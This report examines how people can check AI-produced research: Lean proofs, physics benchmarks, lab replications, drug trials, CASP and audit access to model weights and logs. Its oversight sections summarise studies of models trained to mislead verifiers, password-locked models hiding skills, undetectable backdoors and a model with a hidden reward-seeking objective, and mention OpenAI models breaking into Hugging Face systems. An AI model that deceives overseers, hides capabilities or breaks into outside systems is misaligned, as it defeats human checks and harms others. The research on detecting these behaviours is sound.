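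Some experts now refuse to check AI mathematics unless it is formalized. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question that Alexander Grothendieck had posed some sixty years earlier. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the problem, replied that he was not reading informal AI mathematics and asked for a Lean version, which arrived within hours. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the proof compiled and that the statement was the intended one and used only Mathlib's concepts. The check still required an expert, but he did not have to read the argument.

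Errors in the informal papers are harder to catch. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Mathematicians have always relied on authors they know and journals they trust when there is too much to check, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". Neither helps much with hundreds of papers that an unfamiliar system wrote in one go.

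### Measuring the gap

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) measured how much expertise matters using difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists, who had or were completing doctorates in the relevant field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% if mistakes they later recognised as clear slips are discounted. Skilled non-specialists, many with doctorates in other fields, spent over half an hour per question on average and had full use of the web, but not AI assistants. They answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

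Rein and colleagues paid extra for questions that specialists could answer and others could not, so the gap between the two groups is wider than it would be for typical questions in these sciences. The comparison still helps show what a search engine can replace. A non-specialist can look up any fact in a GPQA question but may not know which facts matter or how to combine them.

GPT-4, the best model Rein and colleagues tested on GPQA, scored 39%. Models have since overtaken both the specialists and the non-specialists, and the best now answer more than 90% of the hardest subset correctly. Rein and colleagues built GPQA to help researchers study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do, and specialists now also need help supervising models on these questions.

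### When the expert is wrong

By October 2026, checking AI's research calculations also required rare expertise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. One problem adapts a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. It took a co-author of the original calculation about a day, and the estimate for other experts is several days.

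The researchers converted the answers to numbers that were hard to guess, and graded each agent on whether its final number matched the expert's. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 on average. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and two open-weight models solved 27 and 21. No model solved the one puzzle Astra missed, which was to find the equation behind a given curve.

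Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers were marked wrong. The researchers took those problems back to the experts who had supplied them. In every case the expert found a subtle error in the original solution, and the corrected answer agreed with Astra's.

This procedure finds only some of the experts' mistakes. When Astra and the expert agreed, there was less reason to recheck the problem, so an error they shared would have survived. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. But the comparison saved a great deal of expert time by directing attention to the few disputed answers.

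Some benchmarks have many errors in their answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known expert-written test. Of 98 rejected items, the auditors traced 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After they removed the faulty questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. They also found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter. Anyone can compare a model's answer with a key, but very few people could check the key itself, so those who relied on it underestimated the models for years.

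The errors that remain are also getting harder to see. Chandra and colleagues note that weaker models made mistakes that would be obvious to an expert, such as using the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem. Opus's mistakes were subtle, and a physicist with a new problem has no answer key, so they must find such mistakes by following the derivation or redoing the calculation another way.

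### Choosing between experts

Someone who cannot follow an argument can still try to judge the people who make it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. She can listen to how they argue, count how many other experts take each side, and find out how qualified people have assessed the two, including by awarding them degrees and posts. She can also look into each expert's interests, biases and track record.

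Goldman thought that numbers were easy to misread. Suppose one expert believes a claim, and the layperson then learns that another believes it too. Her odds that the claim is true should grow by the factor

P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false).

When a second expert agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right are multiplied by the probability that the second would agree if the first were right, divided by the probability that he would agree if the first were wrong. If the second expert judges independently and is right 80% of the time, this factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If he believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and his agreement adds nothing.

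Most mathematicians with an opinion on Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture reject it, but few of them have studied it. Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, argues that Scholze and Stix's report against the proof was widely accepted because neither Mochizuki nor the experts around him could give satisfactory explanations. The opinions of those who merely followed Scholze and Stix should count for little. But Erica Klarreich reported in Quanta in 2018 that several mathematicians who had worked through Mochizuki's papers on their own had already got stuck at Corollary 3.12. Their difficulties carry more weight than the opinions of many people who only read the report. A layperson therefore has good reason to side with the critics, though few independent checks support them.

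Goldman's list works less well when the producer is an AI system more capable than the experts. The system's arguments are the least useful evidence. Goldman allowed that a layperson can notice which expert answers objections and which dodges them, but a system that has learned to write what people find convincing can answer objections convincingly even when its claim is false. Counting how many sources agree also fails if they are copies of one model, because ten matching answers may all contain the same error. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text.

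Test results can serve as a model's credentials if somebody competent has checked the answer key. A model has no career or salary to protect, but the company that sells it has money at stake, and training may have rewarded the model for pleasing its graders.

A model's track record is the best evidence for a non-expert. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can confirm the prediction by looking up on the right day. A model has a similar record if it has produced many correct Lean proofs, or if its disputed answers have repeatedly turned out to be right. But the record covers only questions that somebody could eventually check. A model may be less reliable on questions nobody can check, because training could not easily correct its errors there, and a deceptive model would have the most reason to cheat where it predicted that nobody would find out.

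### Helping weaker judges

If laypeople and experts cannot check a system's answers unaided, developers could train it to make checking easier. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They also trained a larger model to play two roles, a helpful one in which it wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a deceptive one in which it wrote incorrect solutions that would fool the verifier. After several rounds of training, the verifier was harder to fool, and people working under time pressure judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately.

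Training a model only to reach correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. A model trained to write legible solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. The incorrect solutions written to fool the verifier also fooled people more often, so the same method can produce a model that is better at misleading people.

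Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read, and debate helped a great deal. But these judges were able to understand the stories and only lacked access to them, and the debaters could quote passages that software confirmed were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) found that debate beat having the judge answer alone on tasks of this kind, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything and was less capable than the debaters. The dispute between Mochizuki's critics and supporters is closer to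 the second situation.

Later studies used different kinds of judges. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited judges with firm views about COVID-19 and compared debate with advice from a single AI. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), had weaker models supervise stronger ones in several games. They reported success rates for a gap of 400 Elo points between the models. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%.

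Two other experiments examined how assistance misleads people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) compared a model before and after training that rewarded it for answers people approved of. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For some of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

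| Study | Judges | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People who had not read the story | Choose between two answers about it | 60% correct unaided, 88% after a debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with firm views on COVID-19 | Judge factual claims | Debate beat a single adviser by about 10 points |
| Engels and colleagues | Weaker language models | Supervise a stronger model | Succeeded 52% of the time in debate, 10% at finding hidden flaws in code |
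| Wen and colleagues | People with a few minutes per answer | Judge answers about a text, and computer programs | Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% for texts and from 30% to 48% for programs |
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians trained in the use of AI | Diagnose written cases | 85% with sound advice, 73% with planted errors |

Wen and colleagues did not try to make their model deceptive. Their training barely improved the model's answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. The physicians in Qazi's study had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and were free to ignore the advice. Both results suggest that someone who asks one AI whether another is right may become more confident without being better informed.

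Most of these studies used models that are now far out of date, and debate between current models could work better or worse. The evidence favours help that a judge can confirm for herself, such as a verified quotation or a counterexample. When an AI tool flagged a construction in one of Buzzard's own AI-written documents as wrong, it supplied an explicit counterexample. He found this much more powerful than a remark that the argument was hard to follow.

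AI may also reduce the number of people who don't need such help. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Physicists used to learn their trade on problems like those in TheoPhysEval, but Chandra and colleagues now consider such problems unsuitable as first research projects unless everyone understands that the student is solving them only for practice.

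## Checks that need a laboratory or patients

The physicists who set the problems in TheoPhysEval could settle a disputed answer by working through the derivation again. But to find out whether a drug slows a lung disease, someone has to give it to patients, and to find out whether a powder contains a compound that nobody has made before, someone has to test it with an instrument. Computer scientists use the term "oracle" for an outside source of answers that a check must consult. For most claims in biology, chemistry and medicine, the oracle is a physical sample or a living body.

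Checking a claim by experiment takes samples, instruments, practical skill, money and sometimes a licence. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, and that verification is more complex and expensive in the life sciences. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment also uses different mice, chemicals and staff, any of which can change the result. Most people never run the experiment and have only the experimenter's report, much like Easwaran's reader with a printed primality test.

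### Boyle's witnesses

Experimenters faced this problem in the 1660s with Robert Boyle's air pump, which drew the air out of a large glass globe so that Boyle could observe what happened to a barometer or a mouse inside. The pump was expensive, hard to operate and prone to leaks. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) could trace at most seven pumps in the decade after the invention, two or three of which belonged to Boyle at some point.

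According to *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985), Boyle thought that an experiment seen by only one man was not enough to establish a matter of fact, so he looked for ways to let more people vouch for his results. The Royal Society ran the air pump in its public rooms, and Robert Hooke wanted those present to sign the record. For one especially important experiment, Boyle named three mathematicians who had watched, including Christopher Wren. He compared the need for more than one witness to the rule in murder trials, where a conviction requires two.

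Goldman's formula shows a weakness in the comparison. Three men around the same pump are not independent witnesses if they would all miss the same leak. Boyle's contemporaries also judged witnesses partly by rank, and gave an Oxford professor more credit than an Oxfordshire peasant.

Boyle published instructions so that others could build pumps and repeat his experiments. After five or six years, he had heard of only one or two other working pumps. He came to expect that many of his experiments would never be repeated, and said this made him more willing to record their details.

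Boyle's reports were long and included engravings and failed attempts, so that readers could picture the scene as if they had been there. Shapin calls this "virtual witnessing". The reports could reach any number of readers, but they gave them no evidence beyond Boyle's own account.

Circumstantial detail is weaker evidence when a language model writes the report, because the model can produce it without any observation behind it. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on extracting experimental records from solar cell papers. In the fields about stability tests, their most common mistake was inventing a condition that the source paper had left out.

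Boyle's critic Thomas Hobbes criticized the pump itself, arguing that its globe was always full. Witnesses could not see whether it was empty, even though they could confirm that a mouse had died inside it.

### Repeating published cancer experiments

A modern scientific paper is supposed to contain enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to do this between 2013 and 2020 for influential papers published from 2010 to 2012. Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, reported in 2021 how far the project got:

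| Stage | Experiments | Original papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for repetition | 193 | 53 |
| Plan submitted for peer review | 97 | 32 |
| Plan accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

The team could not go ahead with any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone and had to ask the original authors for missing details, such as how many cells they had injected or which strain of mouse they had used. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply.

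Data were even harder to get. At least some were public for four experiments. When the team asked for the rest, authors supplied raw data for 31 experiments, summaries for 27 and nothing for 131. The team also needed special materials for 136 experiments, such as cell lines that no supplier sold, and authors offered to share at least some of them for 94 of those experiments. Offers didn't always lead to delivery. The legal agreement for one piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team remade the DNA itself.

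Each experiment ultimately cost about $53,000. Replications took an average of 197 weeks from choosing a paper to publication, including 90 weeks of laboratory work. A proof kernel can check a proof in minutes, without anyone having to contact the author.

A companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, reported the results. For effects that the original papers had reported as positive, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. Of the 112 effects to which the team could apply five tests of success, 46% passed at least three. The figures cover only experiments that the team finished. Findings whose authors refused to help could be less reliable, but those authors may simply have been busy.

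A failed replication is also harder to interpret than a rejection by a kernel. One study had found that killing certain blood vessel cells made brain tumours shrink. To repeat it, the team needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to carry an added gene. It tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80%. It stopped as costs rose, without having tested the claim about tumours.

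To limit arguments afterwards, the project had reviewers approve each plan before anyone knew the result, much as mathematicians can agree on a formal statement before anyone has a proof. This helped but did not prevent every dispute. In one study, reviewers accepted substitute cell lines at the planning stage, then blamed them when the replication found no significant effect.

### A robot laboratory and its new materials

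Automation can make experiments much cheaper to run, but somebody still has to work out what they produced. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses AI software to choose recipes for inorganic compounds, and robots to mix and heat the ingredients. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* describes the A-Lab as a $2 million facility with three robotic arms and eight furnaces that can make and test up to 200 samples a day. In November 2023 its team reported that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Some human help raised the total to 43.

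The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regularly spaced atoms in a powder and form peaks at particular angles. Software then adjusts a model of the suspected crystal until its predicted pattern matches the measured one.

Chemists at Princeton and University College London reviewed the published patterns and disagreed with the software. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought it had misidentified most of its products, and that the few it had identified correctly were already known.

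Their main objection concerned the order of the atoms. A computer might predict a new compound in which two metals occupy separate, alternating positions, but if the metals instead share the same positions at random, the powder may be a mixture that chemists have known for years. X-rays scatter off electrons, so two metals with similar numbers of electrons look nearly alike, and the same pattern can fit both arrangements. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They argued that a sound test must also check whether known materials could explain the pattern, not only whether the predicted compound fits it.

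The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied within weeks to an early version of the criticism. He supplied more data and, according to Chemistry World, accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, but diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They also removed a compound from the discussion because the software's training data had included it by mistake.

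The correction withdraws the claim that made the work famous, but the two groups still disagree about what most of the powders were, even though both looked at X-ray patterns from the same samples. Other methods could help, such as neutron diffraction, which can often distinguish metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. That would require finding the original powders or making them again.

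The critics, however, found the problem without a laboratory. The A-Lab's team had published its measurements, so a few specialists could use them to check its conclusions. If the team had released only a list of compounds, the specialists would have had to repeat the syntheses first.

### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a result from the company's new biology laboratory. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences and found an enzyme system named ART in the DNA of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent noticed a series of repeats by eye. The repeats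 resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's staff then ran laboratory tests.

Checking that the repeats exist requires little more than the sequences and some training in genomics. Finding out what the system does requires a laboratory. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's own experts did not know what it does. Its function was still unknown in early October, when *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covered a separate dispute over whether a Copenhagen team had made the discovery first in unpublished work.

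The answer could take a while, as it did with CRISPR. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and it took another twenty years for an experiment to show that bacteria use them against viruses. Biologists now have much better tools. To test ART, they could delete the enzyme's gene from a virus, infect bacteria with the altered and unaltered versions, and compare the results. But they would have to guess which bacteria and conditions matter. If they saw no difference, ART might still do something important in other bacteria or under other conditions.

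Other laboratories can test ART more easily than the cancer researchers could repeat old experiments. They can order a gene made from its sequence by a DNA synthesis company, so they don't have to wait for Anthropic to send a sample. They still need the exact sequences and a full account of Anthropic's laboratory procedures.

### A trial that only its sponsor can run

Drug trials are the slowest checks. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

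In an earlier trial, which Zuojun Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3. The groups were so small that chance could account for much of this difference. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo.

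Only a larger trial can show whether the benefit is real. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Insilico owns the drug, so nobody else can run a competing trial in the meantime without the company's cooperation. As the sponsor, it is also responsible for the trial's design, conduct and funding. When the results come out, readers will not be able to tell from the paper whether staff assigned patients at random, or whether they left out some who did badly.

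Medicine has safeguards against this. Sponsors register a trial's main outcome in public before they have results, so they can't quietly switch to a more flattering one. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. Regulators can inspect hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration usually obtains individual patients' records and redoes the main analyses. Its statisticians can therefore catch errors that outside readers can't. But they are still checking the sponsor's data, and they can't run the trial again.

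Success can make a trial harder to repeat. Doctors would have to give some patients a placebo instead of a drug they now believe works, and an ethics board might well refuse to allow it. But as with a Lean proof, the trial's result does not depend on how anyone found the molecule, so patients and regulators can learn whether rentosertib helps without understanding Insilico's AI.

### CASP and the hidden answers

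For some kinds of prediction, a few laboratories can produce answers that everyone else can use. John Moult and colleagues set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, on this principle in 1994. It tests methods for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

CASP runs every two years. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give the organisers its sequence and hold back the structure. The organisers publish the sequence, and teams submit predictions before a deadline. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structure without knowing which team made each one.

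The best-known score is simple to calculate. A program lays the predicted protein over the real one as closely as it can, then calculates the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) The score is the average of the four shares, so shares of 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% give a score of 75. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other team.

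Measuring a protein's structure can take a laboratory years, but anyone with a laptop can recompute the scores once the structures and predictions are public. They still have to trust that no team saw an answer early, because recomputing the scores wouldn't reveal a leak. The risk is modest because many separate laboratories supply the proteins, and any one of them could compromise only a few.

CASP tests a method on a sample of proteins, so its results can't show that each later prediction is correct. The sample also depends on which proteins laboratories happen to be studying. A high score is good evidence of accuracy on proteins like those in the sample and weaker evidence for unusual ones.

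The experimental structures used to check predictions may also become less independent of them. In 2021 Andriy Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that experimenters had received AlphaFold's predictions for seven proteins whose structures they had been unable to solve, and had solved four with their help. But if experimenters routinely use an AI model to interpret their measurements, they could carry some of its errors into the structures later used to check predictions.

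Similar tests could work elsewhere. In CAFA, a related contest, teams already predict what proteins do before laboratories find out. An outside chemist could have given the A-Lab unlabelled powders of known, disordered compounds and checked whether its software misidentified them as new. That would have taken little effort compared with the two years of argument that followed.

### Hiring a laboratory

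People without a laboratory can pay to use one. The cancer project did most of its work this way, through 26 contract research organisations and 22 shared university facilities. It found them on Science Exchange, an online marketplace that had already agreed standard contracts with its suppliers, and quotes arrived in six days on average. Two of the study's authors worked for Science Exchange and held shares in it, which gave them a reason to praise the arrangement. But the study reports many experiments that fell through, which suggests that they did not hide the arrangement's problems.

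Contract laboratories can supply equipment and skilled staff, but not details that a paper leaves out or cells that its authors won't share. Even with an approved plan and the right materials, 51 of the 76 experiments that the project's laboratories started needed changes to the procedure.

Cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely, could help with the missing details. At Emerald Cloud Lab in California, for example, a customer writes the experiment as computer commands, automated instruments and technicians carry it out, and the customer receives the data over the internet. The commands record volumes, temperatures and timings that an author might not think to mention. Another customer can repeat the experiment by running the same commands.

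That makes it easier to repeat a measurement, but the repetition isn't fully independent. If an instrument is badly calibrated, both customers may get the same wrong answer, just as two proof checkers can both fail when they depend on the same memory software. Sending the commands to a different laboratory would be better, provided it has compatible equipment. The customer also has to trust the operator's account of what happened, as Boyle's readers did.

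Cloud laboratories suit standard procedures, such as measuring a compound's purity or how strongly two molecules bind, but are much less useful for growing tumours in mice. AI agents could write the commands for people who lack the training, but Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the texts used to train language models leave out much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work, including what fails. An inexperienced customer might not notice that an agent had designed a poor experiment. The customer also still has to interpret the data, and the A-Lab's problems arose at that step.

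For now, hired and remote laboratories mostly help people who already know what to measure and can pay for the work. That could still let many more people check claims than the handful of groups that own the right instruments, especially claims about molecules that anyone can order.

### Experiments that few people should repeat

Anyone may rerun a Lean proof because a mistake harms nobody, but a mistake in some experiments could start an epidemic. In 2005 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918, to find out what made it so deadly. At first the agency allowed only one scientist, Terrence Tumpey, to handle the live virus.

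Countries generally match laboratory precautions to the danger. Microbiologists may study harmless bacteria on an open bench, but need sealed suits and a specially built laboratory for Ebola. In the United States, anyone who wants to work with the most dangerous microbes and toxins must also pass a government security check. These rules are justified, even though they leave very few people able to check some results.

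Secrecy about the evidence can also be justified. If an AI system designed a virus that it predicted would spread more easily, an open check would require publishing the design, and a careless or malicious reader could build it. A government could instead ask a second, independent licensed laboratory to examine the claim. Scientists can sometimes test one part of a virus in a version that cannot reproduce, which lets more of them take part at less risk.

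Cloud laboratories need their own restrictions because customers never have to appear in person. The operator should know who its customers are and what they are making, and companies that sell DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences, although both measures exclude some honest people.

Most experiments are far less dangerous than this, and a producer shouldn't be able to cite biosafety whenever it wants to withhold its methods. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and students handle common ones in teaching laboratories. Unless ART turns out to do something unexpected, biosafety is no reason to keep other biologists from testing it.

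## Checks that need weights, logs or other private records

Other biologists can test ART without Anthropic's help once they have its exact sequence. But outsiders need a company's help to check claims about how it trained or supervised a model, because the evidence exists only on the company's own computers.

### What each level of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) divides access into four levels. With black-box access, an examiner can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the examiner study the weights and the calculations they produce, and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers related materials, including training data, code, internal test results and records of how the company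 uses the model. Some companies have since let evaluators work inside their offices, which amounts to a further level.

| Access | A question that first becomes answerable here |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model give dangerous instructions when someone asks for them directly? |
| Probabilities | How likely is a particular reply that the model almost never gives? |
| Weights | Can a little retraining bring out a skill that the model does not show? |
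| Data, logs and documents | Did the company train the model on a particular document? |
| A desk inside the company | Do employees know of a problem that nobody has written down? |

A model that has given a thousand safe replies may still be able to give a dangerous one. If a particular dangerous reply comes up once in a million attempts, an examiner who only reads outputs would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An examiner who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is in a single pass through the model, by multiplying together the probabilities of its words. But the examiner still has to think of the reply first, and the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

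An examiner with the weights can also change the model. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Someone who could only ask questions would have to guess the password, but retraining the model on a few good examples often brought the skill back. A company can allow such retraining without handing over the weights, by running the examiner's jobs on its own machines.

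Even access to a model's weights may not be enough to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will find. For some simple kinds of model, they could hide it even from an examiner who had the weights and the training data.

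In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. The result is only suggestive because there were so few teams, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data because the successful teams had both.

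The levels of access don't always build on each other. An examiner who receives internal documents without the weights can read what the company found but can't repeat any of its tests.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and a dangerous model could have done harm there or interfered with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

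### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

An outsider would need extensive access to private records to find out whether the ideas in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

The two mathematicians were trying to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work from rough forces to smooth ones. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. After most of a year of slow progress, they obtained the result for the Euler equations on 15 August 2026, and Lean accepted the proof a week later. They kept it private while they tried to make the AI-written argument readable.

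According to OpenAI, it had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI says it gave statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents, and C and D to others. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a breakdown of the Euler equations with no force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, and one group finished the proof on 5 September.

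Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI two days before that. Alpöge had received tips that the company had heard about their progress, and Buckmaster wanted to explain that the work was a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project. On 6 September he spoke twice with OpenAI staff, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research. They told him that OpenAI had a proof that used a smooth force. "It was a bright red flag," he later wrote, as quoted by Live Science. He knew of almost nobody else taking that route, and he didn't believe a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone.

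That inference is weaker than it may sound. Statements C and D both allow a smooth force, so a team that tried every version of the problem would have tried this one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their work, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Still, somebody at OpenAI who had heard which version was promising could have steered the agents towards it with one prompt. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but a person could pass on a hint without that expertise.

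The two sides also disagree about how much people guided the agents. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had found the proof "with very little human input", but Buckmaster says he gathered from the calls that a whole team had tried several problems and approaches. OpenAI's published account confirms part of this. OpenAI says its staff gave the agents the Euler result, encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and used Codex to combine their best ideas into new prompts. It also says it offered to show the pair every prompt. Buckmaster says he saw one, which turned out to have come from Codex.

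Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of the authorship discussion differ even more. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author. Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. One option was for Buckmaster to be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck says he remarked only that this would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he withdrew the remark at once. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster posted his and Alpöge's results and his own account of events just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day.

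Anyone can now compare the published proofs, but the comparison can't settle whether there was a leak. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports Bubeck's statement that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Howlett adds that the model's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's. A similar method could come from a leak or from the papers that both sides had read, and a different proof could still have started from a hint.

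That leaves the drafts in Codex. OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's sessions might have helped improve its models, and later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the previous two months. The two statements are compatible, because the second covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project or any prompts that Alpöge sent. The type of account they used also matters, because by default OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts but not business accounts, though personal users can opt out. Live Science could not establish which type Buckmaster had.

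These records would settle most of the dispute:

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Account types and privacy settings | OpenAI and the two mathematicians | Whether OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on their sessions |
| Training data for the internal model and its predecessors | OpenAI | Whether the sessions, or anything derived from them, went into training |
| Logs of who opened stored Codex sessions | OpenAI | Whether any employee read the drafts |
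| Prompts to the agents and messages between them | OpenAI | When they turned to smooth forces, and whether a person suggested it |
| Staff messages from late August to 6 September | OpenAI and its employees | What the rumours contained when they reached the team |
| Dated drafts | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Which ideas could have leaked |
| Emails, texts and any recordings of the calls | Both sides | What each side proposed about authorship |

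Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and reading them at a minute each would take one person more than 20 working years. It would make more sense to search for the first mention of a smooth force and read the messages around it, with help from somebody who could recognise the pair's ideas under other names. A copied passage would be conclusive, but finding nothing would be reassuring only if the investigator could confirm that the logs were complete.

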